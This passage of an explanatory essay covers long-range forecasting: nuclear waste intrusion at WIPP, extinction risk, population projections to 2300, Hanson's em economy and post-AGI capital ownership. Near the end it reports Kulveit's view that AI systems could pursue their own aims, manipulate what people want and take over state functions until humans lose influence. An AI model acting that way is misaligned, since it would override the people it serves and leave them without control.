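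| Archaeology or other research | 3.2% | – | – | 3.0% |
| Wells for injecting industrial waste | 1.1%, 29% and 82% | – | – | – |

The highest estimate for ordinary drilling and digging is twenty times the lowest. The Boston and Washington B teams thought that drilling for minerals, oil and gas near the site would end within 300 to 500 years. Washington A thought it could continue much longer, depending on how much future societies valued growth. The teams also disagreed about how long governments would protect the site.

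The near agreement on archaeology means little, because the Boston team did not estimate how often a dig would reach the waste and Hora and colleagues used Washington B's figure instead. Three members of the Boston team gave the three estimates for injection wells by post, without reasons, and Hora and colleagues had less confidence in these estimates. They refused to average across teams because the teams had defined intrusion differently. They considered the descriptions of possible futures more valuable than the probabilities.

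The experts did consider intelligent machines. In Washington A's future of radically rising resource use, machines take over exploration and mining and accidentally tunnel into the repository. Radiation harms machines less than people, so the people directing them take more risks and trust them too much. Most of the 15.8% in the table falls within the first 200 years. The Boston team's own paper, which Hora and colleagues reprint, gives a range for robotics in 1,000 years from none to autonomous and intelligent, and a range for life expectancy from 50 to 500 years. If people lived 500 years, their way of life would hardly be recognisable, but the team did not account for that in its intrusion probabilities.

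The Boston team wrote that no method could forecast intrusions over 10,000 years with any confidence. It expected some future historian to wonder how the team had missed the most important factors, and it recommended repeating the exercise about every 25 years.

### Warning markers

The 1985 standard also required markers, records and other lasting warnings about the waste. Two of the four teams suggested considering no markers, because markers might attract people to the site.

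The Boston team estimated that any surviving knowledge of the site, even a myth, would cut drilling to 60% of the rate expected if everyone had forgotten it. But it also estimated that a myth would make archaeologists fifty times more likely to dig there than if the site had been forgotten. A monument that people noticed but could not understand might therefore discourage an oil company but attract a treasure hunter.

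The Washington A team pointed out that a warning must survive, and that people must be able to find it, understand it and choose to obey it. The team thought effective information would only halve the chance of intrusion. One of its ideas was to build a nuclear waste museum on top of the site, which would preserve the memory of the waste and physically obstruct drilling. The Southwest team warned that future readers might not know any present-day language. Three of its four members expected markers and active controls to be lost in hundreds of years or less, and the fourth expected them to last 1,000 years.

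### The rule that society stays the same

The Department at first planned to use judgements like these. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* describes how it produced an intrusion rate that changed over time by combining estimates of future societies, whether markers would survive and whether they would deter anyone. EPA then took a different approach in *Criteria for the Certification and Re-Certification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant's Compliance* (1996), the rule that governs the site's licence.

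Section 194.25 of the rule requires the Department to assume that the future will resemble the present, except in geology, the movement of underground water, and climate. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Section 25* explains that the Department therefore assumes population density and land ownership around WIPP will stay the same for 10,000 years. The clause on climate, quoted in EPA (2010), requires the Department to document the possible effects of periods wetter than today.

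Section 194.33 applies the same idea to drilling. The Department must calculate how often companies drilled deep boreholes in the surrounding Delaware Basin over the previous 100 years, then assume that they will continue at that average rate, at random places and times, with present techniques. It therefore doesn't have to estimate when the oil will run out or whether robots will do the mining.

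It is reasonable to treat rocks and people differently because geologists have records of how rock and climate changed over far more than 10,000 years, and the processes involved do not depend on human decisions. No comparable record exists for society. Hora and colleagues call predicting what the future will be "folly" and doubt that humans can even imagine all possible future societies.

Nobody can set limits on speculation about future society, so a licence based on it would be arbitrary. An applicant could choose experts who expected stable government and little drilling, an opponent could choose experts who expected collapse, and both could defend their choice, as the gap between 1% and 20% suggests. If they use a century of drilling records instead, both sides get the same number and can check it.

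The objection is that assuming no change is itself an improbable forecast. All four expert teams expected large changes, and the Southwest team gave the United States a 0.1% chance of keeping control of the site. Some animal advocates make the same objection to plans that leave out transformative AI. The rule also allows rainfall to increase while the population stays the same, even though the Southwest team noted that a wetter climate could bring more people to the area.

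Assuming that drilling will continue at its historic rate is cautious, even if that is unlikely to happen. In 1991 the historic rate in the region was 83 boreholes per square mile per 10,000 years, according to Hora and colleagues. Their formula would give a 97% chance that at least one borehole hits waste if that rate continued for the whole 10,000 years and nothing deterred the drillers. Boston's estimate was only 3.7% because it predicted that drilling would soon stop, and the rule does not allow the Department to rely on that prediction. A high chance of intrusion doesn't rule out a licence, because the standard limits the radioactivity released, and a few boreholes might release little.

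The same assumption is less cautious about new technology, because present drilling techniques do not include the mining machines that Washington A gave a 15.8% chance of intruding. The rule could overstate or understate the total danger, depending on which changes occur.

It therefore works better as a shared test than as a prediction. A licence means that the repository should keep releases within the limits if drilling continues roughly as it has, but it is little guide to the world in the year 12000. EPA's *Certification Decision* (1998) applied the rule to WIPP, and the Department must apply for recertification every five years while the site operates. Each new application updates "the present" to conditions at the time. This partly follows the Boston team's recommendation to reassess every 25 years, but the updates end once the site has closed.

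### Designs that need fewer predictions

Planners can also reduce how much they need to know about future people. A passively safe repository keeps working even if nobody guards it, repairs it or remembers that it exists. At WIPP the main barrier is the salt, which slowly closes around the waste. If safety depended on guards, planners would need to know whether a competent government would still exist in thousands of years. The safety of a passive design depends largely on how rock behaves, which geologists can study.

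Planners who rely on passive safety still have to predict some human actions, because a drill can go through a barrier that would otherwise last 50,000 years. They can lower that risk by choosing a site with nothing nearby worth extracting. WIPP does not meet this criterion, since companies extract oil, gas and potash in the surrounding region. If the designers of a sealed site that nobody watches have made a mistake, later generations may not discover it in time, and repairs would be difficult. The case for passive design is strongest when planners trust their knowledge of the rock much more than their knowledge of future institutions.

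Finland's Onkalo repository applies the same principle to a different kind of waste, spent fuel from nuclear power stations. Posiva, the company building it, has dug tunnels more than 400 metres down in ancient crystalline bedrock on the island of Olkiluoto. It plans to seal the fuel in copper canisters and surround them with clay that swells when wet, so that if one barrier fails, the others still slow the escape of radioactivity. Unlike the salt beds of New Mexico, the bedrock has no known oil, gas or valuable ore to attract drillers. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021 and began a trial run without spent fuel in 2024.

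## Projecting the human population to 2300 and beyond

The licence rule for WIPP assumes that the number of people living near the site will not change for 10,000 years. Demographers instead calculate how the world's population would change over several centuries if births and deaths followed stated paths. They leave out AI and global catastrophes, so their projections can serve as a baseline in which no disaster strikes and AI makes no difference. Even if AI made no difference, humans could die out from a natural hazard or by having too few children.

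### Natural risks

The age of our species limits how high the natural risk of extinction can be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses fossil evidence that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years and assumes that the hazard rate for extinction from natural causes has stayed constant.

If the annual risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, they would have had a 10% chance, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* has lasted about 2 million years, which lowers the probable ceiling to 1 in 870,000. Over the 474 years to 2500, these three ceilings correspond to maximum chances of natural extinction of 3.3%, 0.5% and 0.05%.

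One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a step that early humans had to pass before they could study their own past, such as developing language or science. If that step could happen at any time, the ceilings rise by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the survivors who passed it would mostly have done so quickly and would see a short record. The bias becomes severe only if the step could not have happened much sooner than it did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some human groups in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread.

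Other evidence is consistent with these upper limits. Species of human ancestors and their relatives typically lasted 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 years after correcting for gaps in it. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit Earth about once every 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but humans survived the most severe one of the past 2 million years, which occurred 74,000 years ago.

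The method covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, which our ancestors never faced. They think these newer risks are probably greater. The superforecasters in the 2022 extinction tournament seem to have agreed. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, or about 1 in 7,800 a year, which is eleven times the method's ceiling of 1 in 87,000.

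### Gott's argument from our place in time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same 200,000 years differently in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He assumed only that we are observing our species at a random moment in its history. There is then a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of that history. At the start of this middle part, one fortieth of the history has passed, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the future is one thirty-ninth as long as the past. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) applies this to *Homo sapiens* and gets between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

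The same assumption gives a probability for any date. If something has lasted for a time A, the chance that it lasts at least another Y is

P(at least Y more) = A / (A + Y)

For 200,000 years of past and 474 years of future, this is 99.8%.

Gott has tested his formula on other things. On the day his 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. For the 313 world leaders then in power, 295 predictions were right, 17 were wrong and one was undecided. This is about the success rate a 95% interval should have, but the intervals are very wide. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so his predicted remaining time in office was anywhere from 3 days to more than 13 years.

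The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, found some truth in the method but denied that it works in every case. The formula gives anything an even chance of at least doubling its current age, so a 14-year-old dog would have an even chance of reaching 28, close to the record of 29.4. Gott replies that the formula works for a dog chosen at random, and that the oldest dog in a group is special by definition. But then a user has to know whether a case is special before applying the formula.

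Gott himself would not use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see its beginning. Unlike the analysis by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the formula doesn't exclude any cause of extinction, but it does require our moment to be typical. People watching transformative AI arrive would have reason to doubt that, as wedding guests do. The result also depends on what we time. Gott gave human spaceflight, then 32 years old, between 10 months and 1,248 years more. Timing the nuclear age instead, which began 81 years ago, would give between 2 and about 3,200 years more.

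### The United Nations scenarios

If natural hazards are unlikely to end the species by 2500, the baseline depends mostly on births. Demographers measure them with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Replacement fertility, the rate at which each generation replaces itself, is usually about 2.1 rather than 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children.

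The United Nations' *World Population to 2300* (2004) projects every country's population over three centuries. It assumes that fertility in each country would fall to 1.85 children per woman or below, stay below replacement for up to a century, and return to replacement by 2175 at the latest. Life expectancy would keep rising, reaching 87 to 106 years in 2300, depending on the country. Other scenarios use different fertility assumptions.

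| Scenario | Long-run fertility | Population in 2050 | Population in 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.35 | 10.6 billion | 36.4 billion |
| Medium | Replacement, about 2.05 | 8.9 billion | 9.0 billion |
| Low | 1.85 | 7.4 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Constant | Each country keeps its rate of 1995–2000 | – | 134 trillion |

In the long run, the high and low scenarios differ by only half a child per woman, but by 2300 the high population is sixteen times the low one. The medium population is stable because the demographers assumed replacement fertility, and they wrote that fertility held at 1.85 would have made decline inevitable. They called projections over such periods "little more than guesses" and said theirs were not forecasts but were meant to show where current trends would lead, partly so that people could change them. *Dimensions of global population projections* points out that all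 the fertility levels in these long-range scenarios were very close to replacement.

Population has also been hard to project for much nearer dates. In 2004 the medium scenario peaked at 9.2 billion in 2075. The current UN projection peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN projected in 2013, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024). The projected population for late this century therefore rose and then fell within twenty years. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% chance of a peak this century, compared with about 30% a decade earlier.

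Fertility may already be lower than the UN assumes. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), a newspaper report on the UN figures, gives 8.3 billion people and about 2.2 children per woman. But *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that world fertility has fallen below replacement. They expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades before the UN's date.

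### If fertility stays low

In *Long-term population projections* (2024), Spears, Vyas and colleagues dropped the assumption that fertility must return to replacement. They followed the UN's 2022 projection to 2100, then moved every country's fertility by 3% every five years until it reached a chosen level. At 1.2 children per woman, East Asia's current rate, the population falls to 1 billion in 2340 and 500 million in 2380. At 1.4, the population falls to 1 billion in 2370.

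They also asked what would happen if fertility recovered. If it starts rising towards replacement in 2125, the population eventually settles at about 8 billion. If the rise starts in 2175, the population could settle at 2 to 4 billion, depending on how low fertility had been. In their main recovery scenario, in which fertility first moves towards 1.66, each year of delay permanently lowers the final population by about 0.7%, because replacement fertility stops the decline without returning the population to its earlier size.

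Nobody knows whether a recovery is likely. Spears and colleagues note that in 27 countries, women in some generation born since 1950 averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives, and that in none of those countries has the average since returned to 2. They also cite a statistical estimate of a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300. They assign no probabilities to their own scenarios, and they warn that no formal method could accurately predict what people would do once the population became small.

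Newer projections by Samir KC of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) cover a wider range. They take scenarios that climate researchers use and extend them to 2300. In the central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) gives 4.2 billion people in 2300 for that scenario, 58% fewer than in 2100. Across the four scenarios, the population in 2300 ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

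KC's central scenario has lower long-run fertility than the UN's 2004 low scenario but nearly twice as many people in 2300, because its population decline starts from about 10 billion in 2100, while the population in the UN scenario had already fallen to 7.4 billion by 2050. The timing of a fall in fertility can therefore matter as much as its final level.

None of these scenarios comes close to extinction by 2300. Even at 1.4 children per woman, Spears and colleagues project a million births a year in 2495. With a life expectancy of 100, that implies more than 100 million people.

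### What an average hides

A simple calculation shows how sustained low fertility works. If women have 1.5 children on average and replacement is 2.1, each generation is 1.5/2.1, or about 0.71 times, the size of the one before. After ten generations,

(1.5/2.1)^10 ≈ 0.035

so about 3.5% of the starting number remain. If a generation takes 30 years, 8.3 billion people become 287 million in three centuries. It would take nearly 1,300 years to fall below 5,000, the number that counted as extinction in the 2022 tournament.

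Suppose that a separate group of 500,000 people grows by 3% a year, which corresponds to roughly five children per woman. After 300 years, the group has 500,000 × 1.03^300 members, or about 3.5 billion. With continuous compounding, it has about 4 billion.

| Years from now | Everyone else | Fast-growing group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 billion | 0.5 million | 8.3 billion |
| 100 | 2.7 billion | 9.6 million | 2.7 billion |
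| 200 | 0.88 billion | 185 million | 1.1 billion |
| 300 | 0.29 billion | 3.5 billion | 3.8 billion |

This is an illustration, not a projection. It ignores age structure, which would keep the majority's numbers up for some decades, and assumes that nobody leaves the group and that land and food never limit its growth. The group starts as 0.006% of humanity, too small to affect the world average, and outnumbers everyone else after about 240 years. Average fertility rises from 1.5 to nearly 5 because the people with more children become a larger share of the total, although neither population changes its behaviour.

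The same effect produced most of the UN's 134 trillion. In the early 2000s the world's population was growing by 1.22% a year, and 300 years at that rate would have given about 230 billion people. The constant scenario's total was far higher because it held fertility fixed in each country separately, so the fastest-growing countries came to dominate the world's population.

Low fertility can end the species only if every group, including the smallest, stays below replacement. Projections based on the assumption that all countries approach the same fertility rate rule out a lasting exception. KC left out a fifth scenario, in which inequality persists between and within countries, because it was inconsistent with his assumption that countries converge.

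### Do high-fertility groups keep growing?

The Amish in North America and ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, for example, have kept large families while most people around them have smaller ones. Children may copy their parents' family size because of inherited traits or because of religion, schooling and marriage within the group. The illustration holds only if children keep doing so for ten generations.

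Spears and colleagues review evidence that gives some reason for doubt. They cite Vogl, who found that the tendency of children from large families to have large families themselves is too weak to raise overall fertility meaningfully. They also cite Arenberg and colleagues, who found falling fertility in essentially every population and subpopulation they examined, including sixteen subdivisions of India. This is evidence against a general recovery, but weaker evidence against one small exception, because a group that makes up 0.006% of humanity would hardly register in a national survey.

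The result also depends heavily on how many people stay. At 3% a year, the group grows about 2.4-fold in each 30-year generation. If 30% of every generation left before having children, the group would have about 100 million members after 300 years instead of 3.5 billion. If 59% left, it would stop growing. Fertility matters just as much. If the group grew 1% a year and nobody left, it would reach only 10 million in the same period.

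Growth could change the group in ways that lead to smaller families. Half a million people can buy farmland from their neighbours, sell to them and rely on hospitals that others staff. If the group made up most of humanity, it would have too few outsiders to depend on in these ways. Its members would have to do the work that outsiders once did, and some of the schooling and jobs this requires tend to go with smaller families. But the group would only have to stay at or above replacement to save the species, not keep growing at 3%.

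### What transformative AI could change

Demographers have modelled longer lives more directly than any other way AI might alter these projections. The UN scenarios allow life expectancy to pass 100, and Spears and colleagues compared life expectancies of 100 and 120. The difference hardly affected the long-run decline, because most of the extra years come after people have had their children. Much longer lives could matter more. Spears and colleagues' low-fertility projections include about 26 billion future births. If AI helped to stop ageing and nobody born from now on died before 2500, most of those people could be alive at once. The population in 2500 would then be far larger than in any of their declining scenarios, although low fertility would still prevent it from growing indefinitely. They did not model lives that long, or a longer period in which women could have children.

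AI might also make raising children easier. Robots could do much of the physical work, and if people no longer needed paid jobs, they would not have to balance a career with parenthood. In these population models, the modelers choose a fertility rate and calculate the resulting population, so the models can show the effect of a rise to 2.1 but not whether easier parenting would cause one. Spears and colleagues report that past policies to encourage births have generally done little to raise fertility for long. They also note that India's fertility fell below replacement even though few women there have paid jobs and most become mothers young, so freeing women from paid work might not be enough.

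Artificial wombs, which would carry a pregnancy outside the body, are even more speculative. Demographers calculate births by multiplying the number of women of each age by the birth rate at that age. Artificial wombs could make this method unreliable, because births would no longer depend on how many women were willing and able to become pregnant. A government or a small community could then produce a large generation if it could also raise the children. None of the projections described here includes this possibility.

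The wish for children may matter most, and we know least about how AI would affect it. Spears and colleagues expect the alternatives to having a child to keep improving in almost all countries. AI companions and entertainment could speed this up, but people with more free time and longer lives might want larger families. We can enter either guess into the model as a fertility rate, but the model doesn't help us choose between them. The projections also count only biological humans, not brain emulations, and leave out competition between people and AI systems for resources.

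An essay in The Conversation conjectures that most people could eventually change themselves into new species or become software, while some refuse on principle and keep living as "real humans". It compares the latter to the Amish, whose way of life depends partly on the protection of the United States. If such people also had large families, they could eventually make up most of the biological population, as in the illustration above. But they would need land, and their more powerful neighbours would have to let them keep it. The essay suggests that, apart from present threats, the most likely cause of extinction for biological humans would be a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between them and those neighbours.

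## A forecast of a society of brain emulations

Demographers count only biological humans, but *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), describes a world in which nearly everyone is a brain emulation, or "em". The book remains the most detailed attempt to describe a society after machines can do human work, with sections on wages, cooling pipes, war, religion and love.

### One new technology and standard economics

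Hanson assumes that somebody can scan a human brain cheaply and run a working copy on a computer. He then applies standard physics, economics and social science to many aspects of the resulting world. Where he needs a number, he takes the most likely value or one simple enough to build on. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He answers the objection that nobody can foresee the effects of such a disruptive technology by arguing that past forecasters did foresee some social effects of new technologies, if only dimly.

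He also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks to them, so ems keep recognisably human minds. He further assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. If other AI were already as capable, employers might have no use for ems. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a blog review of the book, found that the most uncertain assumptions were those about how hard intelligence is to understand.

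### From cheap copies to subsistence wages

A firm that trains one em as a lawyer can then run a million copies with the same skills, each for the price of the hardware. As long as a lawyer earns more than that price, somebody can profit by adding another copy, and each new copy pushes the wage down. Hanson estimates that once ems copied from 1,000 people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks are available, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. Ems would be poor in this sense and might work 12 hours a day, but they would not have to feel hunger, pain or illness, and they would spend their leisure in luxurious virtual worlds.

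Employers would mostly want copies of the best workers. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, though in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* he puts the number at a few hundred. Most ems would be "spurs", copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire.

Copying would also speed up growth. An economy today can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people, so the supply of labour limits its growth. In an em economy, factories could make workers as fast as they make other equipment. Hanson expects output to double every few weeks, based on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods and on the historical trend in growth rates. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in the first year.

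He expects the era to last only a year or two. The three eras so far were foraging, farming and industry. The economy grew faster in each era than in the one before, and a similar total number of humans lived in each. If the next era follows the same pattern, it will end very quickly. Three eras are very little evidence for a pattern, but physical limits also suggest that such growth could not last. Kardashev calculated that energy use growing at 1% a year would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years, which is about 46 doublings. If the economy doubled every month and energy use kept pace, it would reach that level in under four years.

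The typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience those one or two years as one or two thousand. A biological human aged 30 could expect to outlive that period by decades. Hanson told MIT IDE that he does not know what would follow the era. Even if his forecast is entirely correct, it covers only about two of the 474 years to 2500.

Biological humans could not earn wages in this world. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, who live on their savings and rarely get killed or robbed. Their total wealth would grow fast while their share of the world's wealth fell. Suppose humans own everything at the start, the economy doubles every month, and their investments double every two months. After two years they would be about 4,000 times richer and own 0.02% of the economy. Hanson says their fate is harder to predict than the ems' because they would be marginal to the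 em economy. The economist Bryan Caplan complains in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that the book spends only about 2% of its length on humans.

### Emulation research in 2026

Ten years later, events seem to be happening in a different order. AI systems that learn from data reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, while nobody has emulated a mouse brain, let alone a human one. Progress toward human level has no exact measure, but it would be hard to argue that today's AI is "less than halfway" there. Hanson expected ems within about a century, so they may still arrive on his schedule, but they would then have to compete for work with AI systems already doing it.

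How close we are to brain emulation depends on what counts as an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs, by any mechanism. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it did not.

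Researchers therefore need to record a brain's activity, map its wiring and build a working model from both. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each neuron fire. The cost of mapping has fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the first map of a roundworm's nervous system to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's roughly 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion.

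Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that newer methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Mapping a human brain at the same price per neuron would cost more than $120 billion. Its author, who spent a year researching the subject, once found brain emulation absurd but now thinks that readers may live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably in a few decades.

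Hanson lists three technologies that ems require: fast enough computers, good enough scans and accurate models of brain cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large computers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with simplified neurons. Inferring neurons' behavior from their structure remains an unsolved problem. If cell models come last, Hanson expects the change to be sudden and to start with a few people, because the computers and scans would already be ready.

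In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model was based on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and the company had not released the new part joining the brain to the body. Eon wants to emulate a mouse within two years. A mouse has over 500 times as many neurons, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

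In September 2026, a team from the Janelia research campus, Cambridge and Google published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that links its brain to its body. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report. Human proofreading alone took 44 person-years. Within two days of publication, a graduate student had used the map to fly a virtual insect around the video game Minecraft, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how other programmers connected the map to shooting games and Bitcoin trading.

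The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of those connections or the electrical properties of each neuron. The 2024 model used the same settings for every neuron. In most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find, the virtual fly did not really use its senses to guide its movements. The one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single song and hardly used its vision.

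### If the copied workers are AI systems

Hanson's argument about wages depends on workers being cheap to copy, and would hold even if they did not have human minds. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result without ems. In his model, computers can do all economically valuable work, although humans may keep some of the work that growth does not depend on. As computing power grows, wages converge to the value of the computing needed to reproduce human work, and labour's share of income falls to zero.

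Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of income, because ems are paid for their work. When AI systems do the same work, their owners receive the money. Ownership therefore matters even more in a world of AI workers than in a world of ems.

| Hanson's conclusion | What it depends on | If AI systems do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall close to the cost of hardware | Cheap copying and competition | Likely for any work that AI does as well as people |
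| Wages take a larger share of income | Workers who receive pay | Reversed, unless AI systems earn wages |
| Output doubles every few weeks | Factories that can produce workers | Possible with capable robots, if nothing else slows growth |
| Ems marry, pray and work long hours | Human minds | No reason to expect it |
| Ems leave human savings alone | Ems who retire themselves and feel grateful to humans | Needs another reason |

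Caplan thinks Hanson exaggerated the difference between ems and other AI. Writing on Econlib (2016), he asks why employers would not copy the most robot-like people available, workaholics with little personal life who obey without complaint. If they did, ems would behave much like other AI, and most of Hanson's sociological detail about their lives would be wrong, though his economics would remain largely intact.

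*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that pay will fall towards the cost of computing only for work whose results can be measured. People who can check AI's work and take responsibility for it would remain scarce, so their work would keep its value. But the paper also predicts that AI will erode this advantage. If AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people will gain the experience to become expert checkers, and existing experts will help to train their own replacements.

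*Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, by the economist Tyler Cowen (2026), doubts that change will be so fast. Cowen expects people to have to rebuild every institution, and points out that the United States took 40 years to make the best use of electricity. He thinks AI will take less time than that but more than a year or two, and he does not expect mass unemployment. His argument depends on humans staying involved, since they are what slows the change. In Hanson's world, ems staff the institutions as well as the factories and run 1,000 times faster than humans. Whether growth could approach Hanson's speed depends partly on whether AI systems also take over courts, ministries and boardrooms.

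### Could humans live as owners?

If hardly anyone can earn a living, people need another source of income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine the most obvious one, owning capital. They argue that capital and labour have so far needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so accumulating hammers lowers the return on each one and makes hands more valuable. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between 20% and 40%. Once machines can do all the work, extra machines stay useful without extra people, and capital's share approaches 100%.

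Most people own little of the capital that would gain. Among American households, the richest 1% hold 54% of publicly traded stock and the poorest half hold 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans held none. If national income grew 100-fold and were distributed in proportion to stock ownership, the poorest half's 1% would equal today's entire national income, but people without stock would get none of it. Many poorer Americans own homes, but Trammell and Patel expect cheap houses to gain little value from automation. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines for underused workers to operate.

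Hanson's comparison with retirees therefore works only for people with savings, unless governments redistribute wealth. Trammell and Patel recommend high taxes on large fortunes, especially large inheritances. Such taxes would probably require a worldwide agreement, because robot factories could move to wherever taxes were lowest. A country that attracted enough factories might outgrow all the others combined and become too powerful to punish.

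Trammell and Patel also predict that groups with high birth rates will not come to dominate. Without redistribution, wealth goes to people who start rich, save most of their income and invest with the right amount of risk. A religious minority that grew to billions over three centuries could own almost nothing. But if governments capped inequality, they think the groups with the most children could dominate.

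*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2026), cites their essay as an example of economics that keeps too many assumptions from the human world. A property right is often just an entry in a database, which matters only while a state can and will enforce it. Totalitarian and colonial regimes have often ignored such entries. AI systems might also own capital and spend money on their own aims. They might understand the world so much better than people do that they could change what people want, as parents can change what a five-year-old wants.

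In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero, because AI would create new kinds of capital and know more about them than human investors could. Kulveit also expects people to lose influence over the state as AI takes over the work of officials and security forces. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that a society that no longer needs human labour has less incentive to care about humans.

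Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what follows if automation is complete and capital drives growth. Their conclusions about inequality can be right under those assumptions even if property rights later collapse. They do defend the assumption that democracy could survive. They argue that workers once had power because production depended on them, but that people can also have power because they can cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. Kulveit replies that such weapons threaten humans more than a state run by machines, and that the threat would give states a reason to want fewer humans around. This is a strong objection to their argument, but it does not rule out other arguments that democracy could survive.

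Kulveit also illustrates how uncertainty compounds. If an analysis depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten are right only 0.6% of the time. The 60% is invented, and the calculation treats the assumptions as independent, although real ones are often correlated. For example, if people kept control of governments, both property rights and redistribution would become more likely.

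The problem gets worse over time. Hanson's era would last 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years for typical ems, and he estimates that each would have a useful career of about a subjective century. Human savings would therefore have to survive ten to twenty generations of em officials, none of whom depended on human work. AI systems might also work much faster than people. A good investment strategy alone would not preserve a human claim on their output until 2500.

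### Would copies count as humans persisting?

Whether a world of ems would count as human persistence depends on what we want to last. Most ems would be copies of about a thousand people. They would rarely have children, and most would exist for only a few hours. Hanson writes that most ems would be glad to exist, and he asks readers to see the world from the ems' point of view before disowning them. Caplan objects that Hanson quietly assumes ems to be "just as human as you or me". Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the survival of personality out of their report, so progress in emulation by their measures would not settle that disagreement.

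Some leaders of AI companies have welcomed the idea of digital descendants. In 2016 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud. In 2017 he wrote that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could find a way to merge with machines. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Altman was more cautious in May 2026, when he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The philosopher Émile Torres collects these three statements in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, published in The Nation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that emulations "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but warned that they carry risks.

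Others would accept AI successors that are not copies of anyone. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it, even if humans died out. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page has also imagined humans merging with AI, so the same person can hold both views.

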